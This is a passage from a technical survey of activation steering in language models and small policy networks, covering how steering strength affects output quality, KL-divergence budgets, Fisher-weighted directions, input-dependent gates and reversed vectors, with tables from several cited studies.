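If α keeps growing in the simplified model, all the probability ends up on the tokens with the highest M. A real transformer behaves somewhat differently because a normalisation step rescales the current vector to a standard size before each block of computation and before the output. Once αv is much larger than h, rescaling h + αv gives almost the same result as rescaling v alone.

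Taimeskhanov and colleagues showed that as α becomes very large, the token scores approach a fixed list determined by v and the output matrix. The prompt no longer has any influence, so the model would continue a recipe and a legal question with the same words. Because the output distribution stops changing, cross-entropy levels off instead of growing without limit. A very large negative α leads to a different fixed list, the one for −v.

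### Tests on eleven models

The predictions held up fairly well on eleven language models. These ranged from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to an 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3, and included versions of GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama 2 and Mistral. Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered towards twelve concepts, including joy, evil, lying and medicine. For each vector, they averaged activations over 500 generated passages that expressed the concept and 500 that did not, and added the result at every position of the prompt.

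They then raised the strength to 200 and traced the probabilities of the tokens that were most likely at that strength. The effect of α depends on the length of v and the size of the activations, so 200 means little by itself. Most of the probabilities rose, peaked and fell, while a few kept rising. The most likely tokens usually suited the concept, such as "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" for joy, and "terror" and "murderous" for evil. They were less related to the concept when the vector was added at an early layer. In theory, the tokens with the most extreme M should become the most likely, but this was generally true only at the final layer.

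Cross-entropy, measured on a million tokens of web text, followed the theory most closely. In every model it rose as the strength moved away from zero in either direction, and levelled off at large strengths.

The S-shaped curve was less consistent. At each strength, the researchers sampled 32 completions for each of twelve prompts and used the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to judge whether the concept was present in them. Most curves had the expected shape, but in the appendix the researchers call the prediction only "partially verified". The curves for lying were messier than those for joy, and at some strengths punctuation marks became the most likely tokens and the text degenerated. In the smallest Gemma 3, the curve for evil rose, dipped and rose again. Much of the first rise was a measurement error, because the judge had counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil, and stricter instructions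 removed most of it.

The judge also accepted any word related to the concept, even in a nonsensical sentence, so a curve can approach 1 on this test when the model no longer produces usable answers.

### Invented facts and repetition in summaries

*A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, a November 2024 post, warned that many steering papers either did not measure the damage to performance or used measures that understated it. Multiple-choice tests are particularly poor at detecting this damage, because a model can pick the intended letter and still be unable to write a coherent paragraph.

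*Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2026) measured the damage in summaries of short messenger-style conversations (SAMSum), news articles (NEWTS) and long scientific papers. Thirteen models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, wrote summaries of one, three or ten sentences, depending on the dataset. The researchers built contrastive vectors for topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity, each from 100 pairs of texts, and applied them at eleven strengths from −5 to 5.

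Topic, sentiment and readability all changed with the strength of the added vector. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, average sentiment rose steadily with strength. Topic scores rose up to strength 2 but fell at 5, because the text had become too degraded to have a clear topic. Toxicity hardly appeared below strength 2, probably because safety training had taught the models to avoid it.

Quality fell substantially in all the models at magnitudes above 2, and for toxicity the decline began above 1. Braun and colleagues describe two stages. First, the models invented facts that suited the target. For example, a summary steered towards positive sentiment might report a happy event that was not in the article. Invented facts were more common with sentiment than readability, which depends more on style than content. Then, at higher strengths, the models repeated words associated with the vector.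 Larger models stayed coherent at strengths that badly damaged smaller ones.

The first stage may be harder to notice than the second, because an invented event can appear in a fluent sentence. The study relied mainly on automatic measures, which Braun and colleagues say cannot fully capture subtle inventions. They also tested no strengths between 2 and 5, so the results do not show exactly where the collapse starts.

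They compared steering against prompts that encouraged or discouraged each property. The averages below come from the 1-billion-parameter Llama on news articles. Higher readability scores mean more complex language, so the vector and the encouraging prompt were both meant to lower the scores.

| Property | Steering, −2 | Steering, −1 | Discouraging prompt | Neutral prompt | Encouraging prompt | Steering, +1 | Steering, +2 |
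|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Sentiment | −0.55 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Readability | 6.69 | 6.52 | 7.19 | 6.00 | 5.00 | 4.94 | 5.40 |
| Toxicity | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

At strength 1, steering had about the same effect as the encouraging prompt, and at strength 2 it had a much larger effect on topic and sentiment. But for readability, the prompt was better than the vector at making the language more complex, and the summaries were simpler at strength 1 than at 2, although the scores at 2 varied widely. In larger models, prompting matched steering. Prompts had a negligible effect on quality at any model size.

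Combining a vector with a matching prompt gave the strongest control. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the combination moved average sentiment to about 0.5 in either direction at strengths of ±0.5, while the vector alone needed about ±1.5. The combination also increased the damage at a given strength, especially above 1, so its advantage is that it works at lower strengths. Braun and colleagues judged the combination the best compromise at moderate strengths.

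They also tried switching the vector off at any token where the activation had already moved past the average positive example. In the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, this reduced the damage but also weakened the effect.

### A narrow and movable window

Fan, Cheng and colleagues used a stricter definition of success in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, requiring an answer to express the concept and still address the prompt coherently. They collected 1.4 million steered answers from three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters, covering 150 concepts, 50 prompts and a wide range of strengths. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, labelled each answer as under-steered, successful or over-steered, and its labels agreed well with human annotators' labels.

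As strength increased, under-steering became less common and over-steering more common, so the success rate first rose and then fell. This is compatible with the S-shaped curve, because the concept can keep appearing more often after the answers stop making sense. Across all the strengths tested, contrastive vectors succeeded in only 16% to 22% of attempts, depending on the model. Many of those attempts used a strength far from the best one, but the overall success rate was low even at the best single strength.

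The range of strengths that worked differed greatly between concepts. For some, a small increase in α took the answers from under-steered to over-steered, while others had a broad working range. The range varied less between prompts. Simple features of the text, such as emojis or capital letters, were harder to produce than a persona or a request for clarification. Contrastive vectors succeeded in 9% to 12% of attempts for the simple features and in 20% to 30% for more abstract concepts.

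Useful values of α also differed between methods. Fan and colleagues also built vectors from linear classifiers trained to recognise a concept. In Qwen 3 and Gemma 2, these needed about 20 times the strength of contrastive vectors. In Llama 3.2, the classifier vectors worked at less than a twentieth of the strength they needed in the other two models.

### Predicting whether steering will work

Some failures are not caused by choosing the wrong strength. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) found in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* that a vector's effect varied widely between inputs and, on some, was the opposite of what was intended. Raising α on such an input would probably strengthen the unintended effect.

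Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), found that steering was more reliable when the activation differences of the individual training pairs pointed in similar directions. A developer can check this before steering, but it only indicates how reliable steering is likely to be for a behaviour overall, not which inputs the vector will fail on.

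Fan and colleagues' method, SteerBoost, predicts whether an individual answer will be under-steered, successful or over-steered. It generates the first six tokens with the vector switched on, then runs the same tokens through the unsteered model and compares the activations at several layers. A classifier built from decision trees uses the differences to predict the outcome for the full answer.

SteerBoost's predictions were scored by macro-F1, which averages accuracy-like scores for the three outcomes (under-steering, success and over-steering), with 1 being perfect. For contrastive vectors, it scored about 0.8 on new prompts for concepts in its training data and about 0.7 on new concepts. It recognised 87% to 93% of over-steered answers but mistook 20% to 37% of successes for under-steering. The first two generated tokens provided more than three quarters of the useful information, and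 the direction in which the activations had moved was more informative than the distance.

The method needs a short trial of the vector because it cannot forecast the outcome from the prompt alone. Its main use is to avoid generating full answers at strengths that are unlikely to work. All three models were small, and nobody has shown that the same early signs appear in much larger ones.

### One direction, four tasks

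In the cases so far, raising the strength produced more of a behaviour until the text broke down. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, showed that a single direction can instead produce different behaviours at different strengths. He trained one direction v and four strengths so that each product αv steered a language model towards a different task and none of the other three. One task was to write responses with negative sentiment. The training used gradient descent to make the desired responses more likely, with a penalty based on KL divergence.

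The experiment challenged Chris Olah's claim that distance along a feature's direction represents the feature's intensity. Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, set out this claim in 2024 as part of the linear representation hypothesis. If it were true of every direction, a larger α could only mean more of the same feature. Hewitt refuted the universal claim with one counterexample. In a second experiment, he found two vectors whose sum steers towards a task unrelated to either.

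Part of this effect does not require complicated processing by later layers. In the table for the simplified model, the most likely token is "happy" at strength 2 and "joyful" at strength 3, even though the vector acts directly on the scores. Hewitt's result is more striking because whole tasks replace each other, and an intermediate strength can select one task without the others.

However, he optimised the vector to behave this way. The experiment shows that such directions exist, but not how often a developer would come across one by subtracting averages. Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear and that linearity can be a useful approximation in some contexts. He objects to relying on it in safety work, where he recommends strong evaluations of each intervention instead.

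He also anticipates the objection that a vector built by optimisation is unnatural and so has no bearing on how networks represent concepts. He replies that the usual alternatives are no more natural. He says an average of activations is also an odd object in a space with thousands of dimensions, and that vectors trained by gradient descent steer better while preserving quality. He argues that anyone who relies on the distinction should define naturalness formally and show that the definition excludes his counterexamples, though he allows that such a definition may exist.

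Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* supports Hewitt's doubts about the usual vectors. It compared vectors from four steering methods with the features found by sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break an activation down into a small number of recognisable parts. If a vector encoded its concept, its breakdown should include the matching feature. Across 950 concepts in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the matching feature was among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases, not significantly better than chance. The fault could also lie with the autoencoders, whose features Hewitt does not consider natural either.

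*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a more basic objection, that large groups of different vectors can have indistinguishable effects on behaviour. A successful steering test therefore cannot establish that one of them is the model's own direction for a concept. A developer can still use a vector that works at the strengths tested, but these objections mean that results at two strengths are weak evidence about a third, especially one outside their range.

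### Strengths beyond the natural range

A natural size for an added vector is easier to define than a natural direction. A developer can measure how far an activation moves when the model starts doing a task by itself, and compare that distance with the length of αv. Shih, Winnicki and Darve made this comparison for function vectors in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026). Function vectors come from the outputs of selected attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, averaged over prompts that demonstrate a task.

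Each test used two versions of a prompt with ten worked examples. The correct version paired each input with its proper output, such as an English word with its Spanish translation. The shuffled version paired the same outputs with the wrong inputs, so the examples no longer demonstrated the task. The natural change was the difference between the two versions' activations at the last token. The researchers then added the function vector to the shuffled version and measured how far it restored the correct answer.

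Each effect is expressed as a fraction of the effect of replacing the last token's activation with the one from the correct prompt at the chosen layer and every later layer.

| Measurement | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Median length of the natural change | 2.74 | 0.78 |
| Length of the effective vector | 210.80 | 20.22 |
| Ratio of the two | 77 | 26 |
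| Effect of the vector at full length | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Effect of the vector at natural length | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Effect of copying the correct activation at one layer | 0.01 | −0.02 |

The vectors worked only when they were far longer than the natural change in activation. Copying in the correct activation at the same single layer had almost no effect, so the vectors cannot have worked by recreating that activation.

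A vector's length alone did not always explain its effect. In Llama, four other directions of the same length had little effect or a negative one. In Qwen, three related directions, including the function vector for another task, worked at least as well as the intended one, with effects of 0.61 to 0.67. A random direction reached 0.18. Success at such a high strength may therefore have little to do with the concept the vector was built for. Comparing the vector with others of equal length can test this.

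Shih and colleagues chose one task and one layer per model because steering worked well there, so their ratios may not be typical. They also added the vector at a single token, whereas most steering methods add it at many. In the summarisation study, each vector was a plain difference of means, so at strength 1 it was as long as the average difference between its positive and negative examples. Adding it at that strength changed the sentiment of a summary about as much as a prompt did, and serious damage began at roughly twice that strength.

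Shih and colleagues found that a small edit can also work if it is made in the right place. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to track a changing state and write it down after every move. At the token where the model had just written the state, they shifted the activation by the average difference between the activations for two states, restricted to 16 directions. On two versions of the task, the model's next state followed from the edited value in 80% and 91% of cases, compared with about 2% for edits restricted to other sets of 16 directions. A function vector for the first version reached 64%, although the change it made was more than twice as large and lay mostly outside the original 16 directions.

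## Choosing the strength

Developers usually choose α with a sweep. They run the steered policy at several strengths on validation examples and keep the strength that scores best. Poupart and colleagues did this for their main gridworld comparison, using separate runs to build each vector, choose its strength and test it.

Sweeping takes more work with a language model, because the model has to generate full answers at every strength and a judge has to score them. Testing ten strengths at ten layers on 100 prompts requires 10,000 answers for one vector, and a new vector or model requires a new sweep. Even in the small gridworld network, where Poupart and colleagues scaled their vectors to length 1, the best strength differed between layers, at 0.5 for the first hidden layer and 0.75 for the second.

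The chosen strength can also overfit the validation examples. If no strength makes much difference, which one scores best is largely luck. With contrastive addition fitted to 20 runs, the average strength chosen on the validation runs was 0.11, but steering at the chosen strengths did no better in the test runs than leaving the policy alone. For K-Steer with two demonstrations, the chosen strength was 0.24 with a standard deviation of 0.42 across seeds. Policy gradient steering had a real effect, and its chosen strength varied less, at 0.42 ± 0.11. If the chosen strength varies widely when the developer repeats the sweep, the sweep may be fitting noise.

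Any fault in the score affects the choice of strength. A judge that accepts concept words in nonsensical sentences, like the one in the tests on eleven models, will bias the choice towards strengths that are too high.

### A budget for policy change

A developer can avoid scoring behaviour by setting a policy-change budget, ε, and calculating the strength that would use all of it.

Take a single observation first. As α increases from zero, the log-probability of action a changes at the rate

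g(a) = vᵀ ∇ₕ log π(a | o)

The gradient is the one that policy gradient steering uses, here measured along v. Weighted by the action probabilities, g averages to zero, because the probabilities must still add up to 1. The KL divergence therefore has no term proportional to α, and for small moves it is approximately

D(π ‖ π_α) ≈ ½ α² × (average of g²) = ½ α² vᵀFv

F is the Fisher information matrix. It is the average of the gradient multiplied by its own transpose, taken over the policy's actions and the recorded observations. The single number vᵀFv is the Fisher curvature along v. Setting the approximation equal to ε gives the strength:

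α = √(2ε / vᵀFv)

The developer doesn't need the whole matrix, which would have almost 17 million entries for an activation of 4,096 numbers. For their chess network, Poupart and colleagues measured the KL divergence at strengths of ±0.001 and calculated the curvature from those measurements.

The formula also corrects for the vector's arbitrary length. Doubling v quadruples the curvature and halves α, so αv stays the same. α grows with the square root of ε, so doubling the strength requires four times the budget.

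In the two-action example, g is 0.57 for "up" and −0.43 for "down". The average of g² is 0.43 × 0.57² + 0.57 × 0.43² = 0.245, so a budget of 0.1 gives α = √(0.2 / 0.245) = 0.90. The table also covers other budgets and a second policy that almost never goes up.

| Original probability of "up" | Budget ε | Calculated α | New probability of "up" | True KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.010 |
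| 0.43 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.101 |
| 0.43 | 1.0 | 2.86 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 4.49 | 0.47 | 0.59 |

The approximation is very accurate at the two smaller budgets but falls 14% short at a budget of 1.0. The formula assumes the curvature stays at its starting value. With two actions the curvature is p(1 − p), which drops from 0.245 to 0.066 as the probability of "up" rises from 0.43 to 0.93, so the later part of the move changes the policy less than the formula implies.

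The last row shows the more dangerous error, a true divergence nearly six times the budget. A policy that goes up 1% of the time has a curvature of only 0.0099, so the formula gives a very large α. As α increases toward that value, the two actions become almost equally likely and the curvature rises to about 0.25.

In *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain the curvature in terms of output scores. When a vector acts just before those scores, its curvature is the variance of the score changes it causes, weighted by the original probabilities. A vector that raises every score equally has zero curvature and no effect. The earlier formula for the rise in cross-entropy, ½α² times the variance of M, is a special case.

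### How closely budgets are met

In the gridworld comparison with a budget of 0.1 nats, Poupart and colleagues also measured the divergence each method actually caused on observations they had not used to set its strength.

| Method | Measured KL divergence |
|---|---|
| ReFT | 0.097 ± 0.006 |
| LoRA | 0.138 ± 0.097 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.091 ± 0.002 |
| Policy gradient steering | 0.097 ± 0.004 |

LoRA missed the target because one of its fitted directions had almost no curvature at the start, as in the last row of the two-action table. Policy gradient steering stayed close to the target at this budget and the others tested.

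For this task, the budget and the sweep gave similar results. The strength chosen by validation caused a divergence of 0.107 and an upper-route probability of 0.82, compared with 0.097 and 0.80 for the budget. However, a developer can't use the formula to determine that 0.1 is the right budget. A developer who doesn't know how much change a behaviour needs may end up sweeping ε instead of α, though ε means the same thing for every vector.

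A budget also holds only for situations like those used to set it. In one football experiment, Poupart and colleagues built a vector from matches between group_pressure and defensive_passer. The vector caused a divergence of 0.102 when group_pressure played defensive_passer and 0.126 when group_pressure played itself.

To correct such errors, Poupart and colleagues suggest measuring the divergence at the calculated strength and reducing the strength if the divergence is too high, much as some reinforcement learning algorithms do after each update. They have not tested this and leave it to future work. In the last row of the two-action table, halving α once would reduce the divergence from 0.59 to 0.06. The method would need only forward passes through the policy, but it would still control only the average divergence over the observations measured.

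That average can hide large differences between situations. Suppose the two policies in the table are the same policy in two equally common situations. The average curvature is 0.1275, so a budget of 0.1 gives α = 1.25. The divergence is then 0.19 in the uncertain situation and 0.01 in the confident one.

Meeting the budget also doesn't guarantee a useful effect. Poupart and colleagues scaled each chess vector to change the policy by 0.1 nats, then measured how much it raised the log-probability of the correct move in tactical puzzles. The average gain was 0.417 for vectors at the first of six blocks, 0.152 at the last block and 0.093 in the part of the network that chooses the move.

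### A bound instead of an estimate

The Fisher formula gives a strength that should bring the divergence close to the budget but may push it over. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025), in *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, derived a strength that should keep the divergence below the budget. Their vector shortens a chain of thought, the reasoning that some models write before an answer. For 50 mathematics problems, they paired the model's long reasoning with a concise version by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The vector is the average difference between the model's activations at the end of the two versions, and they added it at every generated token.

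Their bound uses two numbers. The first, a, is the distance the output scores initially move per unit of strength. The second, L, limits how fast that rate can change as the activation moves along v. At strength α, the scores can move by at most aα + ½Lα², and the divergence is never more than a quarter of the square of that distance:

D(π ‖ π_α) ≤ ¼ (aα + ½Lα²)²

The quarter comes from the function that turns scores into probabilities, whose curvature in any direction is at most ½. If the scores change in proportion to α, L is zero and the largest allowed strength is 2√ε / a. Otherwise, Azizi and colleagues solve a cubic equation and apply a safety factor that slightly reduces the result.

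Suppose the vector in the two-action example raises the score of "up" by 1 and leaves "down" unchanged, so that a = 1 and L = 0. With a budget of 0.1, the bound limits α to 0.63 regardless of the starting probabilities. At that strength, the true divergence is 0.05 when "up" starts with probability 0.43 and 0.002 when it starts with probability 0.01. The bound prevents the Fisher formula's sixfold overshoot but leaves much of the budget unused.

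This is mathematically guaranteed only for activations where a and L are correct. Azizi and colleagues estimated both from 50 activations, using the median for a and the 95th percentile for L. About half of those activations have a higher a than the estimate, and the formula may allow too much change there, so in practice the strength is a cautious estimate rather than a guarantee.

With the budget set at 0.001 nats for each next-token distribution, the average reasoning length on MATH500, a set of competition problems, fell from 3,984 to 1,543 tokens for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Its accuracy went from 88.8% to 89.0%. For QwQ, a 32-billion-parameter model, the length fell from 4,508 to 2,222 tokens, and accuracy again did not drop.

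In a test of strengths from 0 to 0.5 on the 7-billion-parameter model, reasoning at first became shorter with little loss of accuracy, but accuracy dropped beyond a certain strength. The calculated strength was close to that point. This is encouraging, but the result comes from one model on one dataset and depends on the chosen budget of 0.001.

A small budget at each token can have a large effect because divergence accumulates over an answer. The KL divergence between whole answers is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, so a budget of 0.001 nats at each token allows up to about 4 nats over an unsteered chain of average length. A budget of 0.1 nats, which is modest for a single chess move, would allow 20 nats over a 200-token answer.

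### Choosing the direction as well as the length

The developer can use the geometry to improve an existing direction as well as to choose how far to move along it, because moves of equal length in different directions can change the policy by very different amounts.

Let q be the direction in which the target behaviour increases fastest, and suppose a move δ increases the behaviour by qᵀδ. If the KL divergence is ½δᵀFδ, the move that increases the behaviour most for a given divergence points along F⁻¹q rather than q. Multiplying by F⁻¹ shrinks the parts of q that change the policy a lot relative to those that change it little.

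For example, an activation might have two numbers, with q = (1, 1) and four times as much curvature along the first number as along the second. A move along q must be (0.5, 0.5) to increase the behaviour by 1, which gives a divergence of 0.625. The move (0.2, 0.8) produces the same increase with a divergence of 0.4. If the divergence is fixed at 0.1, moving in the direction of (0.2, 0.8) increases the behaviour by 0.5, while moving along q increases it by 0.4.

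The developer still has to set the length, by fixing the effect, the divergence or the trade-off between them.

| What the developer fixes | Resulting move δ |
|---|---|
| Increase in behaviour, ρ | ρF⁻¹q / (qᵀF⁻¹q) |
| Policy-change budget, ε | √(2ε / (qᵀF⁻¹q)) F⁻¹q |
| Price of divergence, λ | F⁻¹q / λ |

Poupart and colleagues give the second formula in an appendix but leave its use to future work. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the first formula and calculates F at a middle layer by tracing how the later layers carry a change through to the output.

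FishBack and the other methods were tested on three changes of verb form, such as "run" to "runs", in GPT-2 Small and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3. Each method had to raise the share of probability on the new verb form to the same four levels, from 0.3 to 0.9, so that the methods were compared at equal effects. Each took up to 30 steps towards the target level, and a search between the last two steps found the exact strength needed. The KL divergence was then measured among all the other tokens.

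| Comparison method | GPT-2 Small | Llama 3 | Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive addition | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| Activation addition | 6.52 | 3.50 | 2.93 |
| FishBack without the Fisher correction | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |

Each number is the median ratio of a method's unintended divergence to FishBack's, so values above 1 favour FishBack. The results for the larger models cover early and middle layers. Contrastive addition did better than FishBack in about three cases out of ten. FishBack's advantage mostly disappeared about three quarters of the way through the larger models, where the difference was significant in only three of 36 comparisons. Wang and colleagues attribute this to more even curvature at that depth, which leaves less for the correction to improve.

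The proof that F⁻¹q is the best direction assumes that the quadratic formula for KL is exact, so it does not guarantee a particular divergence in a real model. The direction may be more reliable than the formula. In simulations on artificial models, it had a cosine similarity of at least 0.997 with the true optimum, even though the steps were typically 82 to 1,183 times longer than the distance over which the formula is reliable.

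In the language models, however, they adjusted that direction by fixing the share of it that lay along q, because this share was sometimes so small that reaching the target would have taken impractically large steps. The method also calculates a new direction for every input. On the larger models, this starts with the equivalent of about 280 partial forward passes, which is far more computation than adding a stored vector. Finally, verb endings are unusually easy to measure because each form is a single token, whereas a tone or a tendency to refuse has no corresponding list of tokens.

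Entesari and colleagues use the third approach. Their method, MISVO, adds a separate vector just before the output scores at each position in an answer. It begins with all the vectors at zero, samples several answers, and scores them with any reward function. It then moves each vector by

u ← u + η(g − λFu)

Here u is the vector at that position, η is the step size, and g is a REINFORCE estimate of how the reward changes with u. The term λFu pulls u back in proportion to how much u changes the policy. If g stayed constant, u would settle at F⁻¹g / λ, so the penalty weight λ replaces α. MISVO estimates F once, from the first unsteered answers, and reuses it throughout.

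Entesari and colleagues prove that the gradient of this penalty approaches that of the true divergence over a whole answer as the vectors become small, and they give explicit bounds on the error. The penalty does not limit the divergence, however, and they say the result does not guarantee accuracy for large vectors or over many updates. One source of error is that changing a token also changes the text from which the model predicts every later token.

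They also measure KL in the opposite order, with the steered policy first. The order changes the divergence for larger moves, though it doesn't affect the quadratic formula. In the two-action example at α = 0.90, the divergence is 0.101 with the original policy first and 0.098 with the steered policy first. At α = 2.86, the values are 0.86 and 0.57. Anyone setting a KL budget therefore needs to state the order as well as the number.

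MISVO's main comparison was with Best-of-N, which samples many answers from the unsteered model and keeps the one with the highest reward. On preference and programming tasks, with four models of roughly 1 to 14 billion parameters, MISVO had the highest average reward in six of seven settings, and its answers were about as coherent and diverse as Best-of-N's. Each reward is for the best answer found in the whole search, so the gain does not come from a single vector that a developer could store and reuse.

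### Strengths that change with the input

Because no single α suits every input, some rules set the strength separately for each input, or for each token as the model writes.

| Rule | New activation | What the strength depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed strength | h + αv | Nothing |
| Per-token KL limit | h + α(o)v | The measured change in the next-token probabilities |
| Switch | h + αv above a threshold, otherwise h | Whether the input resembles a stored pattern |
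| Gate | h + s(h)αv | A classifier's output s(h), between 0 and 1 |
| Target projection | h + (c − uᵀh)u | The distance from a target value c |

#### A KL limit at every token

The first rule calculates the next-token probabilities with and without the vector and finds the largest α that keeps the divergence between them within ε. When v is added at the last layer, the divergence can only grow as a positive α increases, so repeatedly halving the search interval will find this α. At earlier layers, the divergence may rise and fall as α increases, so the search may miss a larger allowed α. Checking the divergence at the chosen α still guarantees that it stays within ε at that token.

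In the earlier example, a shared strength of 1.25 gave a divergence of 0.19 in the uncertain situation and 0.01 in the confident one. Limiting the divergence to 0.1 in each situation allows α = 0.90 in the first and α = 2.67 in the second. This prevents the largest changes, but the strength is almost three times as high where the policy was nearly certain, which raises the probability of "up" there from 0.01 to 0.13. That is a considerable risk if the policy was certain for a good reason, such as copying a digit in a calculation.

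The rule uses direct measurements of the policy, so it doesn't need a detector for the target behaviour, but it also doesn't identify which tokens need steering. It adds an unsteered forward pass at each token and usually several steered ones. In the closest existing experiment, on shortening reasoning, the bound applies to each next-token distribution, but Azizi and colleagues use one strength throughout. Their results therefore don't show how much a separate strength at each token would help.

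#### Switches and gates

A detector can control which inputs are steered. CAST, a method from 2025, compares the activation with stored directions and adds the vector only if the similarity exceeds a threshold. If two nearly identical inputs fall on opposite sides of that threshold, one gets the vector at full strength and the other isn't steered at all.

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, replace the switch with a gradual gate. For each layer, they collect activations from text with the unwanted behaviour, such as toxic sentences, and from neutral text that should stay as it is. They average the activations over each text and train a logistic classifier to tell the two groups apart:

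s(h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(wᵀh + b)))

The weights w and the constant b come from training. At each token, the method multiplies the strength by s(h), the classifier's estimate of the probability that the activation belongs with the unwanted text. A token with s = 0.9 gets 90% of the full strength, and a token with s = 0.05 gets 5%. This adds very little computation to a forward pass. The gate also works with methods that transform the activation in other ways, by blending the original and steered activations with weight s on the steered one.

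The choice of neutral text matters when the desired behaviour is narrow. To make a model refuse harmful requests, a developer might use refusals as the examples to imitate. If refusals were also the only examples on which the gate was trained to stay closed, it might open for ordinary questions. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues therefore keep a separate, broader neutral set for such cases.

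In the reported experiments, adding the gate to existing methods consistently improved the trade-off between reducing toxicity and preserving the model's usefulness. It also reduced toxicity more, with less loss of performance, than CAST and two other methods that adapt to the input. In an image generator, a pear vector added at a fixed strength put pears into pictures whatever the prompt, while the gated version did so only when the prompt was about fruit.

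A gate can fail in ways that a fixed strength cannot. If the classifier misses an unwanted passage, the control is effectively off where it is needed, even though α has not changed. If it mistakes neutral text for unwanted text, it causes the side effects the gate was meant to avoid. Suppose 100 of 10,000 tokens need steering, and the classifier catches 90 of them but also flags 5% of the rest. The gate then steers 495 tokens that needed no change, more than five times the number it steers correctly. A fixed strength would have steered all 9,900 neutral tokens, but it would also have steered the ten that the classifier missed.

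Two features of the training make such errors more likely. First, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues trained the classifier on averages over whole texts, but it has to classify single tokens. They used averages because nobody has labelled which words make a sentence toxic, and because the start of a toxic sentence may look harmless. The gate may therefore open only after the harmful part has begun. Second, they trained the classifier on unsteered activations, but in use, steering at earlier layers has already changed the activations it receives. The researchers consider this mostly harmless, because an activation that has already moved away from the unwanted group gets a weaker push.

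At a layer where the classifier cannot separate the two groups, its values will be near 0.5, so every token gets about half the push. The developer can leave out layers where the classifier's accuracy is too low, but this adds another threshold to choose.

#### A target value

A third approach sets where the activation h ends up along the steering vector rather than how far it moves. Let u be the steering vector scaled to length 1. The projection uᵀh measures how far h already lies in that direction, and the rule adds the multiple of u needed to bring the projection to a target c. With c = 2, an activation at 0.5 gets a push of 1.5 and one at 1.8 gets 0.2. An activation at 3 moves back by 1, unless the developer allows pushes in one direction only.

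Moving every activation to the same projection, c, answers the objection in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* that a fixed addition does not account for how much of the behaviour is already present. The developer has to choose c, and the average projection of the positive examples is a natural value. To remove the control, the developer has to skip the edit, because setting c to zero would still move every activation to a projection of zero.

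MERA, one of the methods that Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues compared with their gate, works on a similar principle. It trains a classifier to separate unwanted from wanted examples, then pushes each activation in proportion to its distance from the boundary between them, with a margin tuned by cross-validation. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues object that MERA assumes the text to be left alone is also the text to imitate, which is often wrong.

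The benefit over a fixed strength is uncertain. When Braun and colleagues switched their vector off at tokens that had already passed the positive average, the damage to summaries fell, but so did the effect. The rule also assumes that the projection measures the behaviour. If an unrelated feature of the text gives a high projection, the rule adds no push even though the behaviour is absent. If an unusual input gives a very low projection, the push can be far larger than any the developer tested. Capping the push would prevent only the second error.

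#### Training the strength and direction together

In the methods above, the developer builds the vector first and then a rule for its strength. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues also trained the two together using LinEAS, which learns to rescale and shift the activations at several layers at once. The main training objective is to make steered activations from unwanted text resemble activations from wanted text.

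With that objective alone, the strengths rose to nearly 1 for every token, because nothing in it rewarded leaving neutral text unchanged. The researchers added a penalty for changing the activations of neutral examples, so that training also rewarded closing the gate. A penalty that is too weak leaves the gate open, and one that is too strong may leave unwanted text with too little steering. The penalty also protects neutral text only to the extent that the neutral examples represent what users will ask.

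Joint training allows other functions in place of the logistic one, including ReLU, which is zero below a threshold and then rises without limit. A ReLU gate can set the strength to exactly zero, while a logistic gate always adds at least a small amount of the vector. However, ReLU can also give an unfamiliar activation a strength well above 1.

A direction trained jointly with its strength may also behave unpredictably if the developer later changes that strength. Hewitt's vector was trained together with four strengths, and the model performed a different task at each one. Multiplying a trained gate by 0.5 or 2 gives a control that was not tested in training, so the developer would have to measure its effects again.

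## Reversing the control and switching it off

The rules for choosing α mostly determine its size, with its sign assumed. Reversing a vector does not reliably produce the opposite behaviour. Policy gradient steering worked about equally well in both directions in the gridworld, but many other vectors have very different effects when reversed. Removing a vector is more predictable, but it does not undo what the steered policy has already written, stored or changed.

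### Why a negative strength is not a mirror image

Even if each unit of strength shifts the log-odds of an action by 1, as in the two-action example, the change in probability from adding or subtracting one unit depends on the starting probability.

| Original probability | Probability at −1 | Probability at +1 | Fall | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.269 | 0.731 | 0.231 | 0.231 |
| 0.43 | 0.217 | 0.672 | 0.213 | 0.242 |
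| 0.95 | 0.875 | 0.981 | 0.075 | 0.031 |
| 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.027 | 0.006 | 0.017 |

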